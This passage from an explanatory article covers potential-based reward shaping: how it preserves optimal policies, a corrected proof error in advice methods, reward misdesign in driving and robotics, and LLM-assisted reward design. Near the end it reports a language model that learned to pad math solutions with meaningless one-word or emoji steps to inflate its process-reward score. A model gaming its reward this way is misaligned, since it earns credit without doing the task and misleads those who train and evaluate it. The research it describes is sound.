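| Repaid, with the average subtracted | 1.67 (36.4 steps) | 1.67 (51.8 steps) | 1.26 (51.2 steps) |

With the larger bonuses, the ordinary version made agents take longer routes than necessary, and repaying the bonus shortened them. With the smallest bonus, the ordinary version learned fastest, but the agent without any bonus ended up with the shortest routes. Subtracting the average was essential, although the theorem holds with or without this step. The measured variation is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it may understate how much the results would differ between training runs.

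In a second task, the agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff. An ordinary curiosity bonus distracted it so much that it never reached the goal. An agent with the adjusted bonus did as well as one with no bonus. On a much longer cliff, where a bonus might have been useful, no agent learned a stable policy.

### Rewarding what the agent has learned

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) objects that repaying the bonus at the end of each episode treats information as worthless once the episode is over. An agent that has discovered a dead end in a maze still knows about it in the next episode.

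One solution is to treat the agent's entire history as part of the state. The problem then becomes a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent starts out uncertain about its environment and each state includes everything it has observed so far. The value of such a state is what the agent's physical position would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet, plus whatever the information it has gathered adds. A potential can reflect either part. For example, the number of different squares the agent has visited since training began can serve as a potential that reflects the information it has gathered.

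One of two proved results about these potentials concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program trains the learning agent itself by trying it on many tasks. Here, any potential based on the history leaves the best learning strategy unchanged, and no other kind of added reward does so in every case.

In their test, a learning agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The outer program initially produced agents that switched machines too often. Rewarding them for pulling whichever machine paid out first made them switch too little, because they stuck with the bad machine when it paid out first. When the researchers instead used the count of those pulls as a potential, the outer program found good strategies sooner and still reached the best strategy.

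The other result concerns ordinary reinforcement learning and has a stricter condition. The potential must never fall, and it must have an upper limit. For example, an agent might have 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, it can rise at most 99 times after the first pull. Eventually the potential stops rising, and the agent can no longer gain an advantage by changing its behavior to increase it. This is guaranteed to happen at some point in training, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

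Lidayan and colleagues also tested this on Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car up a hill. They ran each version ten times.

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | The agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward |
| The same distance as an ordinary potential | Safe, but no help |
| The greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed, as a potential | The agent learned to reach the goal sooner |

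They suggest that the ordinary potential failed because the car soon rolls back and loses what it has gained. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far does not fall when the car rolls back, so the agent isn't penalized for building up speed.

### Several agents and several objectives

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping neither removes nor adds Nash equilibria. Each agent may have its own potential, as long as it is 0 in terminal states. The proof resembles the single-agent one. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every combination of actions, so it doesn't affect whether an agent would gain by switching. They also proved that any other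 shaping reward changes the equilibria in some game. Devlin and Kudenko had published a proof of the first result in 2011, while the paper by Lu and colleagues was under review.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent, because some equilibria are much better than others, while all optimal policies for a single agent have the same return.

Grześ discusses a two-agent game that illustrates this. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives both agents a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions. They get 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Always matching is an equilibrium. But if both agents pick at random, the risky route is worth 0 on average, so taking the safe route is an equilibrium too.

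Shaping leaves both equilibria in place, but it can influence which one the agents learn. A higher potential on the safe route encourages the first agent to try it early, and the two may then never get the practice at matching that a higher potential on the risky route would give them. Devlin and Kudenko therefore describe better final performance as a possible benefit of shaping in multi-agent systems, but a bad potential could also lead the agents to a worse equilibrium.

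The rule about terminal states matters here too. If the game ends when the agents fail to match, and that final state has a potential of 30, failing is worth −10 + 0.99 × 30 = 19.7 on the last move. Grześ shows that a large enough potential on such a terminal state creates a new equilibrium in which both agents deliberately fail.

In other tasks a single agent has several objectives, such as speed and low fuel use, with a separate reward for each. There may be no single best policy, only a Pareto front, which is the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Mannion and colleagues proved in 2017 that potential-based shaping preserves this set. Shaping shifts each objective's return by the same amount for every policy, so the policies keep their ranking on each objective.

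### Agents that can't find the best policy

A more basic objection is that preserving the optimal policy may be the wrong aim, because many agents will never find it. Singh, Lewis and Barto made this case in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from, and looked for the reward that leads to the most success. Lidayan and colleagues summarize the 2009 paper as concluding that the best reward depends on the agent's properties and on what the environments have in common. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's computational limits, even if it differs from what the designer wants.

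For example, suppose cell 0 of the corridor has a side exit that gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The designer uses a discount factor of 0.99, so the goal is worth 9.70 and the side exit only 2. But the agent uses a discount factor of 0.5, which gives much less weight to later rewards.

| Reward | Value of the side exit to the agent | Value of walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.00 | 1.25 |
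| Potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with γ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Bonus of 1 for each move to the right | 2.00 | 3.13 |

Potential-based shaping faithfully preserves the agent's mistake. The bonus for moving right, which ruined the original task, now leads the agent to the goal.

The objection applies only to limited agents that fail to find the best policy within their reach, perhaps because they plan only a few moves ahead or have too little time to learn. Other agents can't carry out the best policy overall, for example because they see too little or have no memory, but can still find the best of the policies open to them. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of those policies too, and no other reward can improve on the result, since the task reward already ranks the policies as the designer would.

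For such agents, the objection seems right. A designer who knows an agent's weaknesses and can test many rewards on it may well find one that works better than any potential. But that reward may stop working if the agent improves. If someone raises the shortsighted agent's discount factor to 0.99, the bonus that helped it again makes it go back and forth next to the goal forever. Lidayan and colleagues warn that more powerful algorithms may get better at exploiting a flawed reward.

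A designer can also change the task temporarily. Cheng and colleagues shortened the agent's horizon at first and lengthened it during training. The shortsighted agent could receive the bonus until it learned the way to the goal, but it would go back to the side exit after the bonus ended unless its discount factor γ had also risen. From the fork in cell 0, the goal is worth more than the side exit only if γ is above about 0.58.

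## Can advice about actions be given safely?

The bonus for moving right is easy to think of because a designer often knows what the agent should do without knowing what each state is worth. Anyone who rides a bicycle can tell a beginner to steer towards the goal, but few people could assign a value to a particular combination of tilt, speed and heading. Adding a reward for the recommended actions is unsafe, as the two-door example showed, so researchers have looked for other ways to give an agent this kind of advice.

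### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave potentials to actions as well as states. Φ(s, a) is a number for how promising the designer thinks action a is in state s. They proposed two shaping rewards. Look-ahead advice compares the current state and action with the next ones, s′ and a′:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

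Look-back advice compares them with the previous ones, which we can call s₋ and a₋:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

With look-ahead advice, the shaping rewards cancel along a route as before, and only the first potential is left over. In ordinary potential-based shaping, this leftover is −Φ(s), which the agent can't influence. Here it depends on the action the agent is about to choose:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

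The recommended action has the highest potential, so shaping lowers its value the most. An agent that chose the action with the largest Q′ would be biased against the advice. To remove this bias, the agent has to choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Suppose the designer of the corridor gives every move to the right a potential of 1 and every move to the left a potential of 0. The table shows the values in cell 2. The values for look-back advice are for an agent that has just arrived from cell 1.

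| | Moving right | Moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Q under the task reward | 9.90 | 9.70 |
| Potential | 1 | 0 |
| Q′ with look-ahead advice | 8.90 | 9.70 |
| Q′ with look-ahead advice, plus the potential | 9.90 | 9.70 |
| Q′ with look-back advice | 8.89 | 8.69 |

Without the correction, advice to move right makes the agent move left.

Even with the potential added back, the advice affects the agent's early choices. If all the Q′ estimates start at zero, the agent initially chooses by the potentials alone and moves right. Look-ahead advice therefore works like a set of initial estimates, as state potentials do, but it can give each action a different estimate. A designer who uses a table could get the same effect by starting the estimates at 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left.

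With look-back advice, the agent receives an action's potential immediately and loses that potential divided by the discount factor on the next step. After moving right into cell 2, it will lose 1/0.99 = 1.01 whatever it does next. If it moves right again, it also receives another 1, so its shaping reward for that step is −0.01. If it moves left, its shaping reward is −1.01. A later deduction cancels any new potential it receives, so over the whole route both choices reduce its return by the same 1.01, and it can compare the Q′ values directly.

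However, this reward depends on the previous action, so the environment is no longer Markov unless the state includes that action. There is also no step after the final action at which to subtract its bonus, so the designer has to withhold that bonus or subtract it immediately.

### Turning any reward into a potential

In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to spare the expert from choosing potentials. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, they point out that action potentials can cancel out the reward for following advice. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, without knowing that the action leads from the first state to the second. Ignoring discounting, the shaping reward for taking the action in the first state and again in the second is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that adds the potentials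 back still starts out preferring the action, but it gets no reward for following the advice.

They wanted the expert to specify a reward directly, such as 1 for every move to the right, and the algorithm to find potentials that would produce it. If we call the expert's reward E, the potentials have to satisfy

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the equation for a Q-function with −E as the reward. An action's potential is therefore minus the total advice reward that the agent can expect from then on, and the agent can learn it in the same way as it learns Q. The method repeats these steps:

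1. The agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and chooses its next action, a′.
2. It moves Φ(s, a) part of the way towards −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).
3. It calculates the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), from the updated potential of the new action and the old potential of the previous one.
4. It adds the shaping reward to the task reward and updates Q with Sarsa.

If the agent always moves right in the corridor, the potentials of moving right in cells 0 to 3 settle at −3.94, −2.97, −1.99 and −1. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 1.99 = 1, as the expert wanted. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy, the shaping reward equals E on average once the potentials have settled. They also claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if all the potentials start at zero.

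Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem. The agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the expert gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Like the reward for riding towards the goal, this advice had no penalty for moving back. Each of the 50 runs lasted 100 episodes. When the expert's reward was added directly to the task reward, the agent got worse over time, because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning the expert's reward and stopped pursuing the goal. With learned potentials, it reached the goal and learned much faster than an agent without advice.

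In the second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. The expert gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps the agents managed in the last tenth of each run, first with each method's best discount factor and then with 0.8 for all methods.

| Extra reward | Best γ | Steps with best γ | Steps with γ = 0.8 |
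|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Expert's reward, added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Expert's reward, used as the potential of each action | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| State potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potentials | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potentials did best in both comparisons, but this task is a poor test of whether the method preserves the optimal policy. An agent has to keep the pole up to keep collecting advice rewards, so even adding the advice reward directly worked well. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that adding it directly would still change the optimal policy in principle, because the agent gets no advice reward when the pole is perfectly upright.

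### The error in the proof

The two claims about the method conflict. If the shaping reward converges to E, the agent eventually learns from R + E, the unsafe reward the method was meant to replace.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error and explained it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the 2015 paper, also co-wrote the 2020 paper, so this is more a correction than a dispute between rival groups.

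The 2015 proof adds up the shaping rewards from the very first step. Everything cancels except −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential before any learning. If that is zero, the agent seems to have nothing to add back. But this is true only of the agent's first action. When it makes a decision at a later time t, the sum has to start at t, and what remains is the current potential:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

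The agent therefore has to add Φₜ back, even if all the potentials started at zero. Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing state potentials doesn't have this problem, because their leftover term is the same for every action in a state.

The corridor shows how much the error matters. The table gives the values in cell 2 after the potentials have settled, assuming the agent moves right in every later step.

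| | Moving right | Moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Q under the task reward | 9.90 | 9.70 |
| Learned potential | −1.99 | −2.94 |
| Q′ | 11.89 | 12.64 |
| Q′ plus the learned potential | 9.90 | 9.70 |

The agent prefers to step back, as it did when the designer added the bonus directly.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a grid of four cells. Reaching the goal earned 1, the discount factor was 0.3, and a bad expert gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. For an agent next to the goal, entering it is worth 1. If the agent receives the expert's reward in full, repeatedly stepping away and coming back forever is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, agents that used the 2015 method did not settle on the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. Agents that added the current potential back found the optimal policy.

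The 2015 method worked in the larger grid, where the directly added reward had failed, probably because the agent learned its way to the goal before it could discover that pushing against the right-hand wall gave reward. Once the potentials had settled, an agent there could have collected 1 per step by pushing right against that wall, which is worth 100 in total. But the potentials take time to settle. With the settings that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, the first push lowers the potential to −0.1 and gives a shaping reward of about −0.1, and the reward becomes positive only after about 95 pushes in a row.

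Bahrpeyma warns more generally about potentials that depend on the learner itself, for example on its value estimates or current policy. A proof about the combined system of learner and environment does not show that the original environment's optimal policies stay the same. The learned potentials depend on the learner in this way because they estimate how much advice reward the agent will collect under its current policy.

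### Why the corrected version learns slowly

Adding the current potential back makes the method safe but seems to remove its benefit. When Behboudian and colleagues replaced the bad expert in the small grid with a good one, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than agents without advice.

They attribute this to a mismatch in timing. The agent's Q′ estimates reflect the potentials it had when it received the shaping rewards, but it adds back the latest potentials. If the advice rewards are positive, the potentials of the recommended actions keep falling, so the agent adds back too low a number.

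For example, suppose all estimates and potentials in the corridor are zero and the agent moves right from cell 2 for the first time. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0, so Q′ for this move stays at zero. The potential of the move drops to −0.1 if the agent adjusts it by a tenth of the error. The corrected value of moving right is now −0.1, compared with 0 for moving left, so after following the advice once, the agent prefers to do the opposite. The effect disappears when the potentials stop changing, but by then the agent needs the advice less.

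### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues concluded that it would be better to leave the reward alone. In their alternative, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward only. It still learns Φ from the expert's reward, but uses it only to choose actions. When it isn't exploring at random, it takes the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

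Φ is the negative of the expected advice reward, so subtracting it favors actions that lead to more advice reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, so a larger C makes the advice last longer. Bahrpeyma's classification does not count a method as reward shaping proper if it changes only how the agent chooses actions.

With the values in the last table, the agent would at first step back from cell 2, because 12.64 is greater than 11.89. It would start to move right when ξ fell below about 0.21, which happens in the 41st episode if C is 50. After 50 episodes, the advice would have no direct influence. From then on the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, and it converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions, including enough further exploration.

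This guarantee holds for any advice, however bad, because the agent eventually ignores it, but it doesn't limit how much time the agent wastes first. The fading also depends on episodes ending. An agent that went back and forth in the corridor forever would never finish its first episode, so ξ would stay at 1. The experiments avoided this by limiting episodes to 100 steps in the small grid and 10,000 in the large one.

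PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid with either expert. With the good expert, it learned faster than an agent without advice, though the difference was small because the task was easy. It also sped up learning in the 20 × 20 grid and in a version of the pole-balancing task that ended after 200 steps. In both of these tasks, it did better than the corrected 2015 method.

However, Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and reported the best for each expert. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way before training.

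### Letting the agent judge the advice

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) treats this problem as a two-armed bandit, which resembles a choice between two slot machines. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses whether to act on its own estimates or on the advice, and it then compares the task returns.

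Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but a learning agent gets better with practice. Suppose the advice always earns 0.6 per episode, while the agent's own policy earns 0 the first 30 times it is used and 1 after that. An algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far will mostly follow the advice, so the agent may take a very long time to use its own policy 30 times.

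The simplest of their three methods, Lazy PIES, follows the advice half the time and the agent's own policy half the time until the advice's average return falls below the policy's. It then drops the advice permanently. In the example, the agent's own average passes 0.6 after about 75 of its own episodes, or roughly 150 episodes in total. Because the method never drops the agent's own policy, bad advice can't permanently prevent the agent from learning the task. However, an unlucky run of returns may make the method discard good advice.

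The other two methods, Racing PIES and UCB-PIES, use confidence intervals to make such errors less likely. They assume that the expected return from each option never falls as the agent uses it more. Past returns then give a lower limit on future ones, and a neural network extrapolates the improvement so far to estimate an upper limit. Racing PIES drops an option when its upper limit is below the other's lower limit.

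These methods also assume that using one option doesn't affect the return from the other. Satsangi and Behboudian call their assumptions strong, and this one looks doubtful, since following advice is meant to produce experience that improves the agent's own policy. They still report that all three methods benefited from good advice and recovered from bad advice in a simple bandit problem, a navigation task, pole balancing and the video game Pong.

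### Correcting the reward during learning

Another repair keeps the advice in the reward. Bahrpeyma describes Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), a 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues in which the agent estimates the returns from the task reward and the shaping reward separately. If an action looks worse for the task than the current policy but would still come out ahead in total, the agent reduces that action's shaping reward. If an action looks at least as good for the task but would fall behind in total, the agent raises its shaping reward.

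In cell 2 of the corridor, with the original bonus of 1 for each move to the right, moving left is worth 12.64 in total and moving right 11.89. An agent with accurate estimates would subtract slightly more than 0.75 from the reward for moving left, making it worth slightly less than moving right. Unlike potential-based shaping, this correction depends on what the agent has learned about the task. The guarantee also requires the learning algorithm to settle on a stable policy.

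Forbes and colleagues developed ADOPS for curiosity bonuses, but the formula could also be used with an expert's reward. Bahrpeyma reports that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. With expert advice, the difficulty would come at the start of training, when the agent needs the advice most but its estimates are too poor to show which parts to correct.

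## Do builders of robots and language models follow the rule today?

Judging by research on self-driving cars, most builders do not follow the rule. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did.

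The extra rewards encouraged cars to stay near the center of the lane, pass other vehicles, keep their distance, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These habits are usually good, but each can sometimes be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and found that eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance. Knox adds in his lecture that none used a recognized method of safe shaping. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping, and only one mentioned a harmful effect. In that paper, a car in a racing game failed to find the best route around the track because its reward kept it in the center.

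One of the eight came close to the potential-based form, apparently without aiming for it. Its reward, for the driving simulator CARLA, adds up changes in several quantities, including distance along the route, speed and how much of the car is on the sidewalk. A car can't gain reward by driving in circles. But it loses reward when it mounts the sidewalk and gets the same amount back when it leaves, so (ignoring discounting) it can drive along the sidewalk for a mile with no net penalty. Rewarding changes is right for hints, but driving on the sidewalk is bad in itself, so the car should lose reward at every step it spends there.

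### A crash that beats staying parked

Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The other two scored the parked car higher, but they still allow many crashes before parking scores better than driving. One of the reward functions gives 1 for getting past an intersection and −10 for a collision, along with a small penalty per step that we can ignore here. Ten safe crossings then make up for one crash, so a car that crashes slightly less than once per ten safe crossings scores higher than a parked one.

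Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometers per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for the racing game, which real-world standards don't fit.)

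A designer might defend the small penalties by arguing that a car that loses too much for each crash will learn not to move, and so will never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a better policy, or writing the correct penalty into the task reward and temporarily reducing it during training. The reduction is then a separate shaping reward, which stops affecting the best policy once the penalty reaches its full size.

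These errors are mostly in the task reward, so potential-based shaping would have preserved them. A designer can find them by comparing the reward function's rankings with people's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score, based on this kind of comparison, for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, though the score may mislead if the person states those preferences inaccurately.

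The audit covers papers only up to early 2021, and classifying a reward as shaping takes some judgment when nobody has written down the task reward separately. But these limitations can't easily account for a count of zero out of eight.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that this is common outside driving too. Of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

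They then tested whether a reward tuned for one learning algorithm works with another. In their test task, an agent in a small grid has to stay fed for as much of a 200-step episode as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

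Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With one reward function, agents were fed for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm usually scrambled the rankings as well.

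A reward function can therefore be overfit, meaning it suits the setup in which someone tuned it and little else. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If researchers tune the reward for their own algorithm and then run a rival on the same reward, the rival may lose only because the reward wasn't tuned for it.

In a separate study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could for the same task. All had experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, though most were students. The available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, which was 1 for each step when the agent was fed, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. In 53% of cases, the optimal policy under the final reward function was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water.

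Booth and colleagues counted a participant as having overfit if the participant had discarded a reward function that did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfit. This test is fairly easy to fail, because the participant may never have used the algorithm that exposed the difference. The wrong optimal policies are more worrying, because no choice of algorithm can fix them.

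One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and the worst to be both, and chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 |

The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 for every step there, while on the way to the food it may get thirsty again and lose 1 per step. Most participants (83%) chose their rewards this way, by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

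In effect, they had written potentials and used them as rewards. If the designer kept the plain task reward and used these four numbers as a potential with γ = 0.99, the hungry agent would gain 0.99 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.297 when it quenched its thirst, then lose 0.003 for each further step at the water.

Knox and colleagues object to changing the definition of the task to suit an algorithm. But they consider tuning appropriate when the designer has defined the shaping reward separately, because the task then stays fixed. They also accept changes to the task reward when the designer has learned something about what they want by watching the agent.

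### What walking robots get rewards for

Rewards for walking robots are usually weighted sums too. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot that also handles objects, gives a typical example. The largest term rewards the robot for moving at the speed and in the direction it has been told to:

exp(−(error in velocity)² / 0.25²)

This term has a weight of 1. When the command is to walk at 1 meter per second, the robot gets 1 at every step if it walks at that speed, 0.02 if it walks at half that speed, and almost nothing if it stands still. A similar term for turning at the right rate has a weight of 0.5. Smaller terms penalize rocking, collisions and slipping feet, and others encourage the robot to lift its feet high enough and put them down gently.

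The speed term rewards the robot for being in a good state, the kind of reward that led to endless hovering in the corridor example. Here it is correct, because walking at the right speed is the whole task and the robot should keep doing it. The foot terms are harder to classify. A robot that had mastered walking wouldn't need a hint to lift its feet, but the terms may also be part of the task if the designer cares how the robot walks.

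In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based terms on a humanoid robot. They note that most earlier studies of potential-based shaping used grid worlds and other small problems, while robotics had mostly relied on ordinary shaping. Potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster than ordinary ones, but they were much less sensitive to their weights, which made them easier to tune.

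The theorem helps explain the second result. If a designer multiplies an ordinary bonus for upright posture by ten, the best policy may be to stand up straight and neglect the speed command, whereas the weight of a potential-based bonus doesn't affect the best policy. The small gain in learning speed is also unsurprising if the robot already gets feedback on its walking speed at every step, since shaping helps most when rewards are sparse.

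*MAPL* (2026), which learns rewards for walking robots from preferences about several aspects of their movement, reports a larger benefit. When the researchers removed a term based on differences in potential, the robots learned more slowly and ended up performing substantially worse on all four tasks. A truly potential-based term can't change which policy is best, so if this term was one, the robots trained without it had not found the best policy. When the researchers added the same term to two competing methods, it often made training unstable or stopped progress early. They blame the poorly structured rewards those methods produced, but the result also fits the mixed record of shaping with neural networks.

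### The case for shaping freely

Robot builders have a good reason to use terms that change the best policy. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that a robot trained by reinforcement learning can walk stably but crouch too much or waste energy. The researchers therefore reward patterns from human walking, such as stepping in a regular rhythm and pushing off strongly. If a crouching robot follows the speed command just as well as an upright one, a potential-based term will not make walking upright the better policy, so a designer who wants a natural gait has to include it in the task reward.

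Designers also judge the robot by what it does, so they can accept a reward whose optimal policy is wrong if the trained robot walks well. They catch many mistakes, too. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had noticed them during testing and changed the reward. A reward that is wrong in theory may get the best results from a limited learner, as with the shortsighted agent in the corridor.

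Another option is to remove the shaping terms once the robot has learned from them. *SHOES* (2026) trains a four-legged robot in two stages. In the first, the reward combines a term for following speed commands with shaping terms for posture and for a trot, in which diagonally opposite feet move together. In the second, the robot adapts its walking to new conditions, and the researchers set all of these shaping terms to zero. When they kept the terms, the robot stood still or walked too cautiously. The network from the first stage stays frozen, so the robot keeps the gait it learned without still being rewarded for it.

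Some builders guide the robot without adding rewards by hand. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes methods that learn natural movement from recorded motion and others that hold the robot up with simulated forces, then gradually withdraw them. The second approach makes the task easier at first, as Selfridge and colleagues did with a longer track. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) replaces the weighted sum of rewards with constraints on the robot's behavior. The researchers used this to teach a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up. They wanted to avoid trial and error, which they suspect is behind many published successes, though papers often leave it out.

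Better algorithms may also reduce the need for shaping. Weyrer and colleagues report that about 20 years after the original bicycle experiment, researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent that balanced a similar bicycle and steered it to the target. They say this shows that shaping is unnecessary, but they seem to mean mainly that the agent didn't need separate networks for balancing and steering.

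### When a language model does the tuning

Since about 2023, researchers have been using language models to do the trial and error of reward design. In Eureka, a well-known method, a language model writes several reward functions as code. The method trains an agent with each one, keeps the best and prompts the model to improve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows why this can work. In one round on a task where a robot arm had to press a button, the best of eight reward functions produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded.

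The paper compares six methods of this kind on simulated robots. Most of the reward functions they produced were again weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The researchers also tried 30 variations on the methods, and only four clearly helped. (They mention that people sometimes call the manual version of this process "graduate student descent".)

The researchers then checked whether agents with high scores behaved as intended. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents reached at least 75% of the benchmark's maximum reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of these nine agents and rated all of them as unnatural. To rule out that training had merely found odd solutions, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backward and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about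 as much reward as the trained agents.

In another task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's arm. One agent scored well while pressing at one point with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both involved in the research, did the ratings, but judging the hopping or the force doesn't require a large panel.

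Potential-based shaping would not have prevented any of this, because the fault was in the benchmark's own reward. A faster search finds such faults sooner. The researchers expect the gap between the score and what the designer intended to widen as the methods improve, unless the objective includes how the designer wants the task done.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Language models that solve mathematical problems receive a sparse reward. The model writes a long solution, and a program checks whether the final answer is correct. To give the model earlier feedback, researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step.

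Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such scores help during training. They generated the training data for the process reward model automatically. After each step of a sample solution, a language model completed the solution eight times, and they labeled the step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

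A label of this kind reflects the solution so far more than the step itself. If the model reaches the correct answer from a certain point 30% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 94% of the time. A pointless step can get a good label because the model can still reach the answer after it. The score is therefore an estimate of how promising the current state is, which makes it a natural choice of potential.

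Gao and colleagues first added the scores together, as earlier researchers had done. Each step earned its score, between 0 and 1, and a correct final answer earned 5. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on these rewards with PPO. It learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some only a single word or an emoji.

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps, such as one containing only the word "nothing", scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these scores were positive, each step added to the total, and the whole solution received 146.42. At 0.13 per step, 39 meaningless steps add up to more reward than a correct answer.

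Like the language model, the bicycle that rode in circles could keep collecting reward without making progress, because it lost no reward for moves that brought it no closer to its goal.

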